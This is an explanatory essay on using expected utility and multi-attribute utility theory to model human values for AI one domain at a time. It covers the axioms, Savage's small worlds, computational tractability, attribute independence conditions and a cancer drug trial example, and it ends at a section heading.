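# Modelling human values for AI with expected utility in particular domains

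## What is expected utility, and what does a utility function say about a person?

Expected utility theory describes choice under uncertainty by ranking a person's options by the average worth, to that person, of each option's possible results. Daniel Bernoulli published an early version in 1738. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in 1944, and it is now the standard account of rational choice in economics and in much of philosophy. AI researchers adopted it because they needed a way to specify a machine's goals. Some use it to model human values one domain at a time, where a domain is a bounded kind of decision, such as which patient receives a donated kidney or how much room a car leaves a cyclist.

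The theory needs only a few terms. An outcome is a way things might turn out, in as much detail as matters to the person choosing. A lottery is an option whose outcome depends on chance, with stated probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize. To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers go to preferred outcomes. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

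EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

### A sure 50 dollars or a coin flip

Suppose Ana can have 50 dollars for certain, or flip a fair coin that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The coin flip pays 50 dollars on average, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would value the two equally. Many people take the sure 50. Expected utility theory can account for this choice without treating it as a mistake. Let Ana's utility for a sum of money be its square root. The sure 50 has a utility of about 7.07, while the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she takes the sure money. She would take any sure sum above 25 dollars over the coin flip, because the square root of 25 is 5.

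The square root is a concave function, so it flattens as the amount grows. Ana's first 50 dollars add 7.07 to her utility and the next 50 add only 2.93. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion by this flattening. Someone with a straight-line utility function would be indifferent between the coin and a sure 50 dollars. Someone whose utility was the square of the sum would take the coin, because its expected utility would be 5,000, compared with 2,500 for the sure 50 dollars.

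Bernoulli argued that it can make sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. The square-root rule gives the same result when applied to a person's total wealth. If a man has 10,000 ducats, keeping them gives a utility of 100. Buying the ticket leaves him with an even chance of 21,000 or 1,000 ducats, for an expected utility of about 88. If he has a million ducats, keeping them gives 1,000 and buying the ticket gives about 1,000.5, so buying is slightly better.

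### Where the numbers come from

The square root was an assumption, and we can't observe Ana's true curve directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, following an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, used lotteries to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

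The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and every comparison between lotteries would stay the same. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless.

Stretching a utility scale unevenly can change which option has the higher expected utility, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry without an umbrella is best, carrying the umbrella comes next, and getting wet is worst. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, taking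 it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Taking the umbrella scores higher only if carrying it sits more than 0.4 of the way from the worst outcome to the best, because 0.4 is the chance of a dry day. It sits halfway up the first scale and a third of the way up the second. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to guide decisions that involve risk.

Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. Their utility functions will be identical. A system that serves many users might add up their utilities, but this requires a further assumption about how to align their scales, which the theory does not provide.

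### The four axioms and the theorem

So far the examples have assumed that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on preferences alone:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
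- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes that lottery worse.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would trade A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A ends up with the original item and less money, and the trades can be repeated. Continuity implies that people who prefer ten dollars to nothing, and nothing to death, would accept some small enough chance of death for ten dollars. Many people deny that they would, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Continuity does rule out absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against killing an innocent person whatever is at stake. It is hard to say how such a rule should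 treat the many acts that carry a tiny chance of killing someone.

Critics have objected most strongly to the other two axioms, completeness and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and the possibility that some goods can't be compared among four major challenges to expected utility. If some goods can't be compared, preferences are not complete. Many people also violate independence in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

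The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always ranks lotteries by its expected value. That function is unique apart from scale and shift. The holiday example illustrates most of the proof. Continuity guarantees that each outcome, like Bangkok, has an equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Now take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, 1/4 of Cardiff and 1/4 of Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller does not mind if the organiser replaces the Bangkok prize with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller then has a 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 chance of Cardiff and a 3/8 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of the original lottery is also 5/8. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of the best prize,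 and the traveller prefers the lottery with the bigger chance.

The proof starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. Ana doesn't have to calculate anything, and the theorem is no evidence that a utility function in her head causes her choices. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have objected that a person whom the theory can represent as maximising expected utility can also fit a different model, with other beliefs and another rule of choice. Showing that the expected utility model is the right one requires a further argument.

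Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities were given, as in a casino. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and proved, from a longer list of axioms, that a person's preferences among acts with uncertain results can determine both a utility function and a unique set of personal probabilities.

### Describing, prescribing and helping

Economists often use expected utility theory to predict what people will choose, while philosophers more often use it as a standard for how people ought to choose. Evidence against the predictions does not settle whether the standard is sound, since people may fall short of it. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) distinguishes a third use, called prescriptive, which is to help real people, who make mistakes and cannot make up their minds, choose better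 without overriding their concerns.

Their main example comes from a study of hypothetical lung cancer treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment itself, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. For treatment B the figures are 100, 79 and 26. Researchers asked 238 patients with other conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to choose between them. 37% preferred B when the results were given as numbers of survivors, and 61% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. A theory based only on outcomes and probabilities cannot describe this behaviour, because both were the same in the two versions.

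Bell and colleagues suggest a way to advise a patient who wavers between treatments A and B. They picture 100 balls, each marked with a result for A and a result for B, so that the two results match on 78 of them. Those 78 can be set aside. Among the remaining 22, treatment A has 10 balls for death during treatment and 12 for living at least five years, while treatment B has 21 for dying between one and five years on and one for dying sooner. The adviser then makes A slightly worse and B slightly better, so that A becomes an even chance of dying in treatment or living more than five years, and B becomes the certainty of living one to five years. A patient who still prefers A after these changes should, by independence and transitivity, choose A in the original decision.

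This uses the independence axiom as a thinking aid, and the people who devised the aid were wary of it. The patient might want to know whether she would later learn how the other treatment would have turned out, because regret matters to her, and the reduced problem leaves regret out. The adviser may also have talked her into a preference she never had. Bell and colleagues doubted that people have orderly utility functions at all. They wrote that such functions "do not really exist", though building one may still be useful as a guide to action. On that view, a utility function for organ allocation or driving is partly a product of the questions used to build it.

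According to *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?*, psychologists built new models to fit people's violations of expected utility, while decision analysts mostly continued to defend the theory for practical work. The article also notes that most people in real situations try to follow the most basic principles of rationality, though they are likely to fail when matters get complicated.

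### Preference, value and welfare

The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use it to represent preference, so to say that an outcome has higher utility for Ana is to say that she prefers it. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure which outcomes are objectively better. The formulas are the same on every reading, so we can't tell from the mathematics which of these a given utility function captures. That depends on where the numbers came from, and numbers that come from people's choices between lotteries represent preferences.

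A person's preferences can differ from their welfare, meaning how well their own life goes. A father may prefer to die rather than let his child die. His utility function then assigns the higher number to the outcome in which he is dead. The axioms allow this because they do not require selfishness. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that one preference ranking is not enough to describe a person, and that we need one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both.

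Preferences can also differ from values, meaning what a person considers important on reflection. A smoker may choose a cigarette every time and still consider health more important, but a utility function fitted to the smoker's purchases reflects only the preference for cigarettes. Choices also depend on beliefs about the world. Someone who swallows the wrong pill because of a bad label has a false belief and ordinary utilities, but an observer who sees only the swallowing cannot tell whether a false belief or unusual utilities explain it.

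Utilities also don't record a person's reasons. One person may rank a younger patient above an older one because the younger patient has more years of life ahead, and another because the younger patient has waited longer. Their utilities for the two outcomes can be identical, and the difference appears only in a case where the younger patient joined the list last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory acknowledges that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe why a person prefers what she does. Utilities can still reflect moral considerations, but only if the outcomes include them. For example, they can reflect a doctor's lie if "the patient recovers" and "the patient recovers after the doctor lied to her" are listed as separate outcomes.

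Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. Some economists, in the tradition of revealed preference, identify it with choice. Preferences are then automatically complete, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that account, someone who presses a button to choose between two patients may have no ranking of them at all. The dispute over completeness centres on this possibility, which a log of button presses cannot confirm or rule out.

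### Reward, objective and loss functions

AI researchers adopted expected utility theory largely through their definition of an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the AI theorist Marcus Hutter's claim that every task requiring intelligence can be expressed as maximising some expected utility. Naudé lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions and reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions in AI. An objective function gives the number that training raises or lowers. A loss function measures error, so training lowers it, and it amounts to a utility function with the sign reversed. A reward function is used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its actions and tries to collect as much reward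 as it can over a sequence of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a person's preferences and derived the utility numbers from them. An engineer who writes a loss function starts with the numbers, so the theorem does not guarantee that they match anybody's preferences.

A program that labels photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous might use a common loss function that counts 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one. For a mole with a 10% chance of being cancerous, "harmless" has an expected loss of 0.1 and "cancerous" 0.9, so the program answers "harmless". But a patient may think a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With her weighting, "harmless" has an expected loss of 2 and "cancerous" still 0.9, so the program should answer "cancerous". Counting all errors alike is therefore also a judgement about what matters, even if the engineer didn't think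 of it as one.

When rewards add up over time, adding a constant to each one can change which choice is best. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and can take a route of 3 steps or one of 10. The short route is better, with a total of −3 against −10. Adding the same constant to both totals would not change this, as in the holiday example. But adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the totals 3 and 10, so the robot takes the longer route.

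## Why model values one domain at a time?

The axioms of expected utility theory allow a single utility function to rank kidney allocations, overtaking manoeuvres and films together. The case for building a separate function for each domain rests on three premises: the theory suits problems whose outcomes someone can list in advance, people will make trade-offs within a role that they would refuse to make in general, and nobody can compute the best choice across a whole life at once.

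### Problems small enough to examine in advance

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage describes a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one result if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so there are six possible results, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. Once the cook has a utility for each result and a probability that the egg is good, the cook can choose the act with the highest expected utility.

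Savage thought a decision problem would ideally be a single choice of a plan for one's whole life that covers every contingency. He summed up this ideal in the proverb "look before you leap", but he called the literal attempt "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to carrying it out. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. His compromise between this proverb and its opposite, "cross that bridge when you come to it", was to isolate a problem small enough for a person to look before leaping. He called such a problem a small world.

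The economist Ken Binmore thinks expected utility theory is valid only in particular domains. The axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that consistency takes work. Someone makes snap judgements, notices that two of them conflict, revises one and checks again. Savage did this himself when he learned that his answers to Allais's pair of choices broke the axioms. But a person can finish the process only if she can think through every piece of information she might later receive. If she can't, a surprise such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 may give her good reason to change her mind in ways that break the axioms. Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere to surveyors who use Euclid's geometry on the whole globe. That geometry works for a field, but the angles of a triangle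 that spans continents add up to more than 180 degrees.

Binmore also claims that Savage called it ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world. This overstates the text, because Savage was ridiculing the attempt to plan a life in full, and he kept the full plan as the ideal that small problems approximate. One utility function for everything would be a mistake in principle on Binmore's view, but merely unattainable in practice on Savage's. Either view gives a designer reason to start with a bounded problem.

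But a domain need not be a small world. Savage admitted he had no general rule for choosing small worlds and left the choice to judgement and experience. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, yet Savage thought no one could fully plan a game of chess. Chess players can list the possible results (win, draw and loss), but they can't examine every line of play. On a public road, engineers can't even list everything that might happen. So the argument works better for choosing which of several known patients gets a kidney than for driving.

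Naudé used the same two proverbs to argue that expected utility restricts AI systems to small worlds, and that all the AI systems of 2023 operated in them. He counted chatbots and search engines as narrow applications, and inferred that worries about aligning AI with human values may become less urgent. But general assistants and agents now work across domains. One system may answer a medical question, write software and book a flight for the same user. His premise that AI systems are narrow therefore no longer holds, and it cannot support his reassurance about alignment.

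His claim about the theory still holds, and it is now a reason not to give a general agent a single utility function, because such an agent will often meet situations nobody examined in advance. A designer can still write a function for one task, but then something must keep the agent within that task.

### Trade-offs within a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that AI systems should simply maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. But they accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. In other settings, they argue, a reward function may not capture even one person's values.

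A transplant coordinator might agree that three extra years of expected life for one patient outweigh another patient's six extra months on the waiting list. She would probably refuse to say how many years of a stranger's life her sister's friendship is worth. Her job determines which attributes count, such as medical benefit and waiting time, and which don't, such as a patient's wealth. It also gives her a reason to choose between the patients, because giving the kidney to no one would be worse than making an imperfect choice.

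Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow normative standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A system with a narrow job would have standards specific to its task or context, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A utility function can capture a standard that consists of trade-offs, but it fits badly when the standard is a flat prohibition, such as a rule against operating without consent.

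They also warn that developers who pool people's answers tend to confuse judgements based on a single norm with overall preferences. For example, someone can judge one reply more polite than another without thinking it better overall.

The coordinator's willingness to answer is also weaker evidence of a common scale than it looks, since she may name a number only because the form has a box for one. People in the same domain may have different roles, too. A surgeon, a hospital manager and a patient on the list could each accept trade-offs but disagree about which attributes belong in the utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that their paper covers many topics briefly and does not aim to settle any of them. Their premise about narrow contexts is plausible, but a designer would have to check it in each domain.

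### The cost of deciding everything together

Even if someone could list every outcome and put them all on one scale, finding the best plan might take too long. Suppose a person faces 50 decisions with two options each. Those 100 options combine into 2⁵⁰ plans, more than a quadrillion. If she can treat the decisions separately, she needs only 50 comparisons.

The economist Modibo Camara studied what this implies for expected utility. In the model of Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, a person makes many decisions at once, each from a short list of lotteries. The result is a row of numbers (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), such as the income from each of n investments. The first theorem concerns choices that meet three conditions:

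- Rational: they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- Tractable: a computer program could make them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.
- Symmetric: swapping two of the numbers makes no difference to the person, as with a dollar from one investment and a dollar from another.

The theorem also assumes P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nobody has proved but most computer scientists believe. It implies that no fast method exists for a large family of notoriously hard problems. Under these assumptions, the person's utility function must have the form

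u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Maximising a function of this form amounts to making each decision without regard to the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

This rules out many ordinary utility functions. Suppose Ana, from the previous section, holds many bets at once, and her utility is the square root of her total winnings. Any function of the required form satisfies u(0, 0) + u(1, 1) = u(0, 1) + u(1, 0). For Ana, the left side is √0 + √2, about 1.41, and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so her utility does not have this form. If P ≠ NP, no program can quickly find her best combination for every set of bets. The same is true for anyone whose utility is a curved function of total income, because only a straight-line function of total income has the required form, and a person with that utility is indifferent to risk.

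The proof turns a known hard problem into a set of bets. The solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and must choose true or false for each letter to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Camara turns each letter into a choice between a "true" ticket and a "false" ticket. A random draw then picks one condition, and a ticket pays 1 if its truth value satisfies that condition and 0 if not.

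If the person's utility is her largest single payout, it equals 1 whenever at least one of her tickets satisfies the condition, so her expected utility is the share of all conditions that her tickets satisfy. Anyone who could always pick the best tickets quickly could also solve the hard problem quickly. Camara builds more complex translations of the same kind for every other symmetric function that is not a sum.

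A domain groups many decisions, while this theorem separates every decision from every other. Camara also proves results that drop the symmetry condition, under a stronger conjecture, and these allow some decisions to interact. For example, someone choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat can work out the best purchases for each place, then choose the place. The results rule out utility functions whose interactions become too dense as the number of decisions grows. They allow a function that adds up across domains if only a few decisions interact within each one, so they support modelling domains separately under that condition.

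The arguments for modelling values one domain at a time do not establish that anyone's values add up across domains. If they don't, a function that adds them up is easy to maximise but wrong, and the loss can be severe. Camara proves that, for many objectives, no quick method whose choices fit expected utility can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable payoff, though some quick methods that violate the expected utility axioms can guarantee at least half. A designer who cares more about results than consistency might do better to give up the axioms than to split decisions by domain.

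People's habit of deciding things separately also doesn't show that their values are separate. Vorjohann's *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* (2020) models the habit as an inability to process changes in several dimensions at once, which distorts the trade-offs people make between them.

The theorems also describe how the work grows as problems get longer, so they don't show that any single problem is hard, since a program could store the best answer to it. Critics object that computer scientists judge a method by its worst case, even though it might take a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies that a person could stop after a minute and accept a poor choice in the remaining 1%, but she would then no longer maximise expected utility, which requires the best choice every time. Many engineers would accept those poor choices, so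 computing time is a weaker reason for separate domains in practice than in theory.

### Where a domain ends

The hardest problem for modelling one domain at a time is deciding where to draw its boundary. Savage introduced it with a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The value of these seemingly certain outcomes depends on later events. The convertible will be worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family caused a financial emergency, and be glad he bought one if prices rose sharply. Each outcome in the small problem is therefore a gamble in a larger one, which Savage called the grand world. Outcomes in an AI designer's domain also depend on things outside it. For example, "ten more years of life" is a different outcome for a kidney patient who can afford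 good care afterwards than for one who can't.

A utility in the small problem is therefore right only if it equals the average utility of everything that may follow in the grand world. Savage proved, somewhat to his surprise, that these averages always work as utilities within the small problem if it satisfies his axioms, but the probabilities can still be wrong.

Suppose Jones thinks his holiday has an even chance of happening. Compared with having no car, the convertible is worth 3 units to him if he gets the holiday and 1 unit if he doesn't, so its average utility is 2. A ticket that wins him the convertible only if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. He values it as much as a 3/4 chance of the convertible in a lottery unrelated to the holiday, since 3/4 × 2 is also 1.5. An analyst who studies only his choices among tickets for the car will conclude that he thinks the holiday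 is 75% likely.

The analyst then advises him on a hotel voucher that costs 40 dollars and is worth 60 if he goes and nothing if he doesn't. At a 75% chance of going, the voucher is worth 45 dollars and he should buy it, but at his true 50% it is worth only 30 and he shouldn't.

A badly placed boundary between domains can also reverse a choice when all the probabilities are correct. In an example from Camara, a person can eat only one fruit before the rest spoils. She chooses between a ticket for an apple if a coin lands heads and a ticket for an apple if it lands tails. She has the same choice for a pear, with the same coin. In Camara's version the tickets in each pair are equally good, but suppose the heads tickets give a whole fruit and the tails tickets give 0.98 of one. If apples and pears are separate domains, she picks heads in both, because each heads ticket has an expected utility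 of 0.5 and each tails ticket 0.49. She then goes without fruit half the time. If fruit is one domain, she should take heads for one fruit and tails for the other, which raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 0.99.

Her utilities for apples alone and pears alone were accurate, so more questions about either fruit would not have exposed the mistake. Two advisers could fail a family in the same way if one picked the best pension, the other picked the best house, and the pension and house both lost their value in the same slump.

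Savage worked out when the probabilities in a small problem can be trusted. Learning the result of any chance event in it must not change, on average, how much better one outcome is than another. The numbers in a lottery draw meet this condition because they don't affect what a car is worth to Jones, but news about his holiday doesn't meet it because it could change the car's value to him. A designer can ask the people whose values a function is supposed to represent whether such news would change their preferences, and widen the domain if it would. But Savage could not find a way to verify the condition in general without, as he put it, "taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but still considered the lack of a workable test a reason for caution.

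## How is a utility function for a domain built from several attributes?

Outcomes within a single domain usually differ in more than one way. A cancer drug may shrink a patient's tumour and also damage her nerves, and she cares about both. An attribute is a way in which outcomes differ that matters to people, such as cost or years of life. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way to handle several attributes in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the classic text of multi-attribute utility theory.

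An analyst can measure the utility of each outcome separately when there are only a few, as with the three holiday cities, but ten attributes with five levels each make 5¹⁰ outcomes, almost ten million. Keeney and Raiffa instead look for regularities in a person's preferences that allow a few small functions to replace one large function over all the outcomes.

### The five steps

The analyst works with the person whose values the function should represent, and does the following:

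1. List the attributes. The list should cover whatever matters in the domain without counting anything twice. "Years of life gained" and "alive after five years" overlap, so a list with both would overcount survival.
2. Scale each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. If a patient is indifferent between a certain 40% shrinkage of her tumour and a coin flip between 0% and 100%, then 40% gets a utility of 0.5.
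3. Test whether her preferences about some attributes depend on the levels of the others.
4. Choose the simplest formula that the answers allow.
5. Set the weights, which are the numbers that say how much each attribute counts against the others.

The weight of tumour shrinkage is the utility of an outcome that is best on shrinkage and worst on every other attribute. To find it, the analyst asks the same kind of question as about Bangkok in the holiday example, but the two prizes are now the outcome that is best on every attribute and the outcome that is worst on every attribute.

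Weights therefore depend on the range of each scale. Suppose a health planner gives a weight of 0.6 to years of life gained, on a linear scale from 0 to 20 years, and 0.4 to months of waiting saved, on a scale from 0 to 12. Each year is then worth 0.03. If no available programme gains more than 10 years, the analyst may shorten the scale to 10, and the whole range of years is then worth 0.3, against 0.4 for waiting. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.43 for years and 0.57 for waiting. Waiting time now has the larger weight, although the planner would trade years for months exactly as before. The importance of survival compared with waiting depends on how much of each is at stake.

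### Three independence conditions

Suppose cancer drugs differ in how much they shrink the tumour, how bad the side effects are and how many clinic visits they require. Three conditions on a patient's preferences matter for the choice of formula, and an analyst can test each with a question:

- Preferential independence concerns sure outcomes. A group of attributes has it if the patient's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the levels of the rest. Question: "With mild side effects, would you rather have 80% shrinkage and eight visits a month, or 50% and one visit? And with severe side effects?" If the answer changes, the condition fails.
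- Utility independence is the same idea for lotteries. Question: "With mild side effects, what certain shrinkage would be as good as a coin flip between 0% and 100%? And with severe side effects?" If she says 40% in one case and 25% in the other, the condition fails.
- Additive independence holds if she cares only about the chances of each attribute's levels, and not about which levels occur together. Question: "Would you rather flip a coin between a drug that works without side effects and one that fails with them, or between one that works with side effects and one that fails without them?" She should be indifferent.

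If additive independence holds for all the attributes, so do utility independence and preferential independence. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, think judgements of utility independence are natural and common, because they are judgements about relevance, which people make fairly well. By contrast, *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes even preferential independence as a strong condition that real preferences do not always meet.

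### When to add and when to multiply

Additive independence gives the simplest formula, a weighted sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Here each u is the scaled utility of one attribute and the weights k add up to 1. If additive independence fails but every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the formula gains terms in which the attributes multiply. With two attributes it is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂, where K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁·k₂)

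This value of K makes the utility of the best outcome equal 1. If the weights add up to 1, K is 0 and the formula turns back into a sum.

*Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for cancer drug trials. One design uses two attributes, whether the drug works and whether it causes severe side effects. Working without severe side effects has a utility of 1, working with them 0.5, failing without them 0.3, and failing with them 0. So k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3, K is about 1.33, and the last term adds 0.2 when both attributes are at their best.

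In the coin question, an even chance of (best, best) or (worst, worst) is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An even chance of (best, worst) or (worst, best) is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. In both lotteries the drug has a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of causing side effects. A weighted sum depends only on those two chances, so it gives both lotteries the same value whatever the weights. This person prefers the first lottery, so no additive function can represent their preferences.

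The error can change a treatment decision. Suppose drug A works without side effects in half of patients and fails with side effects in the other half, so its expected utility is 0.5. Drug B works with side effects in 55% of patients and has no effect, good or bad, in the other 45%. Its expected utility is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.41, so the patient should take A. But B is more likely to work (55% against 50%) and only slightly less likely to avoid side effects (45% against 50%), so it scores higher on every weighted sum that gives more weight to working than to avoiding side effects.

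K is positive here because each benefit is worth more in the presence of the other. It is negative when one benefit can substitute for another. A hospital with two backup generators might assign a utility of 0.9 to having one working generator and 1 to having two, so the interaction term is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8.

With more attributes, the analyst's workload depends heavily on which conditions hold. The table shows how many numbers the analyst needs for ten attributes with five levels each, after setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0.

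| What holds | Formula | Numbers to elicit |
|---|---|---|
| No independence | A separate utility for every outcome | 9,765,623 |
| Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear: a term for every combination of attributes | 1,052 |
| Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest | Multiplicative or additive | 40 |
| Additive independence | Weighted sum | 39 |

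The multilinear form has 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n attributes, which *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) calls "quite daunting". If a client's preferences meet only the weaker condition, an analyst working with many attributes must either ask hundreds of questions or use a simpler formula, knowing it is wrong in places.

Designers often choose the weighted sum. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), which learns weights for heart transplant policy, calls it the canonical form for preferences over several attributes. An engineer who writes a reward function as a weighted sum assumes additive independence, even if nobody has tested it. As the table shows, the multiplicative form for ten attributes needs only one more number than the weighted sum, so a designer who suspects that two benefits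 reinforce each other has no good reason to leave the interaction out. But the multiplicative form has a single interaction constant, K, so either all the attributes reinforce one another or all substitute for one another.

### Groups of attributes that overlap

Generalised additive independence is a middle course. It allows some attributes to interact and treats the rest as additive. Suppose a film service describes films by start time, length and genre. A viewer minds a three-hour film at ten in the evening but not at six, and likes comedies late and documentaries early. For any given start time, though, her feelings about length don't depend on genre. Her utility function then has the form

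U = f(start time, length) + g(start time, genre)

Start time appears in both parts. With five levels per attribute, the analyst fills in two tables of 25 numbers instead of one table of 125. To test the condition, the analyst offers the viewer two lotteries with matching probabilities for each pair of start time and length and each pair of start time and genre. The viewer should be indifferent between them if the condition holds.

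Bacchus and Grove draw this structure as a graph, with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that interact. In the film example, every path from length to genre passes through start time. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has such a graph that matches its independences exactly, and that an analyst can derive the formula from the graph. The decomposition also makes expected utilities faster to compute. If every attribute interacts with every other, the graph doesn't simplify the formula or speed up the computation.

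The parts have no meaning on their own, because adding 0.1 to f for every late film and subtracting 0.1 from g for every late film leaves the total unchanged. An engineer who inspects only f might then conclude that the viewer likes late films more than she does. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* partly addresses this problem for models in which attributes interact only in pairs. It shows that if the total never falls when an attribute improves, it can always be split into parts that never fall either.

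### A drug trial where the formula misfired

Hall and colleagues ran into these problems while designing a trial of four doses of a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. An algorithm uses the results so far to pick the dose for each small group of patients, so it needs a function that trades off the response rate against the rate of serious side effects.

Hall and colleagues began with an existing method. The clinical team named three combinations of response and side-effect rates that it considered equally good, and a formula extended these answers to all other combinations. In simulations, the algorithm tended to get stuck on low doses when the best dose was one of the two highest. The team then compared pairs of doses that the utility function ranked as equal, and strongly preferred the one with the higher response rate. When the researchers tried the function with utilities of 0.5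 and 0.3, the team again strongly preferred one of two supposedly equal doses, this time the one with fewer side effects. Hall and colleagues thought the team's original answers might reasonably reflect its preferences, and blamed the formula.

Their replacement keeps the two-attribute form and assumes utility independence, but it gives each attribute a curved scale that bends at a reference point, such as the response rate of current care, and is steeper below that point than above it. To set the curve, the analyst asks which guaranteed response rate would be as good as a coin flip between a drug with a 40% rate and one with a 60% rate. They set the weights of the two attributes at 0.25 and 0.15, which leaves 0.6 for the interaction. In 2,000 simulated trials for each of ten scenarios, the new function was better at finding the best dose when the candidate doses lay near the limits of acceptable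 response and side effects. Because the patients were simulated, the result shows that the algorithm works if clinicians' values have this shape, but not whether they do.

They also object that the older function gives the same expected utility to a certain 75% response rate and a coin flip between 100% and 50%. This is correct for a single patient. She has a 75% chance of responding either way, so expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent. A preference between the two makes sense only for someone who cares about the whole population that will later receive the dose. A function built for the population should therefore not be reused to advise one patient.

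### Deriving the quality-adjusted life year

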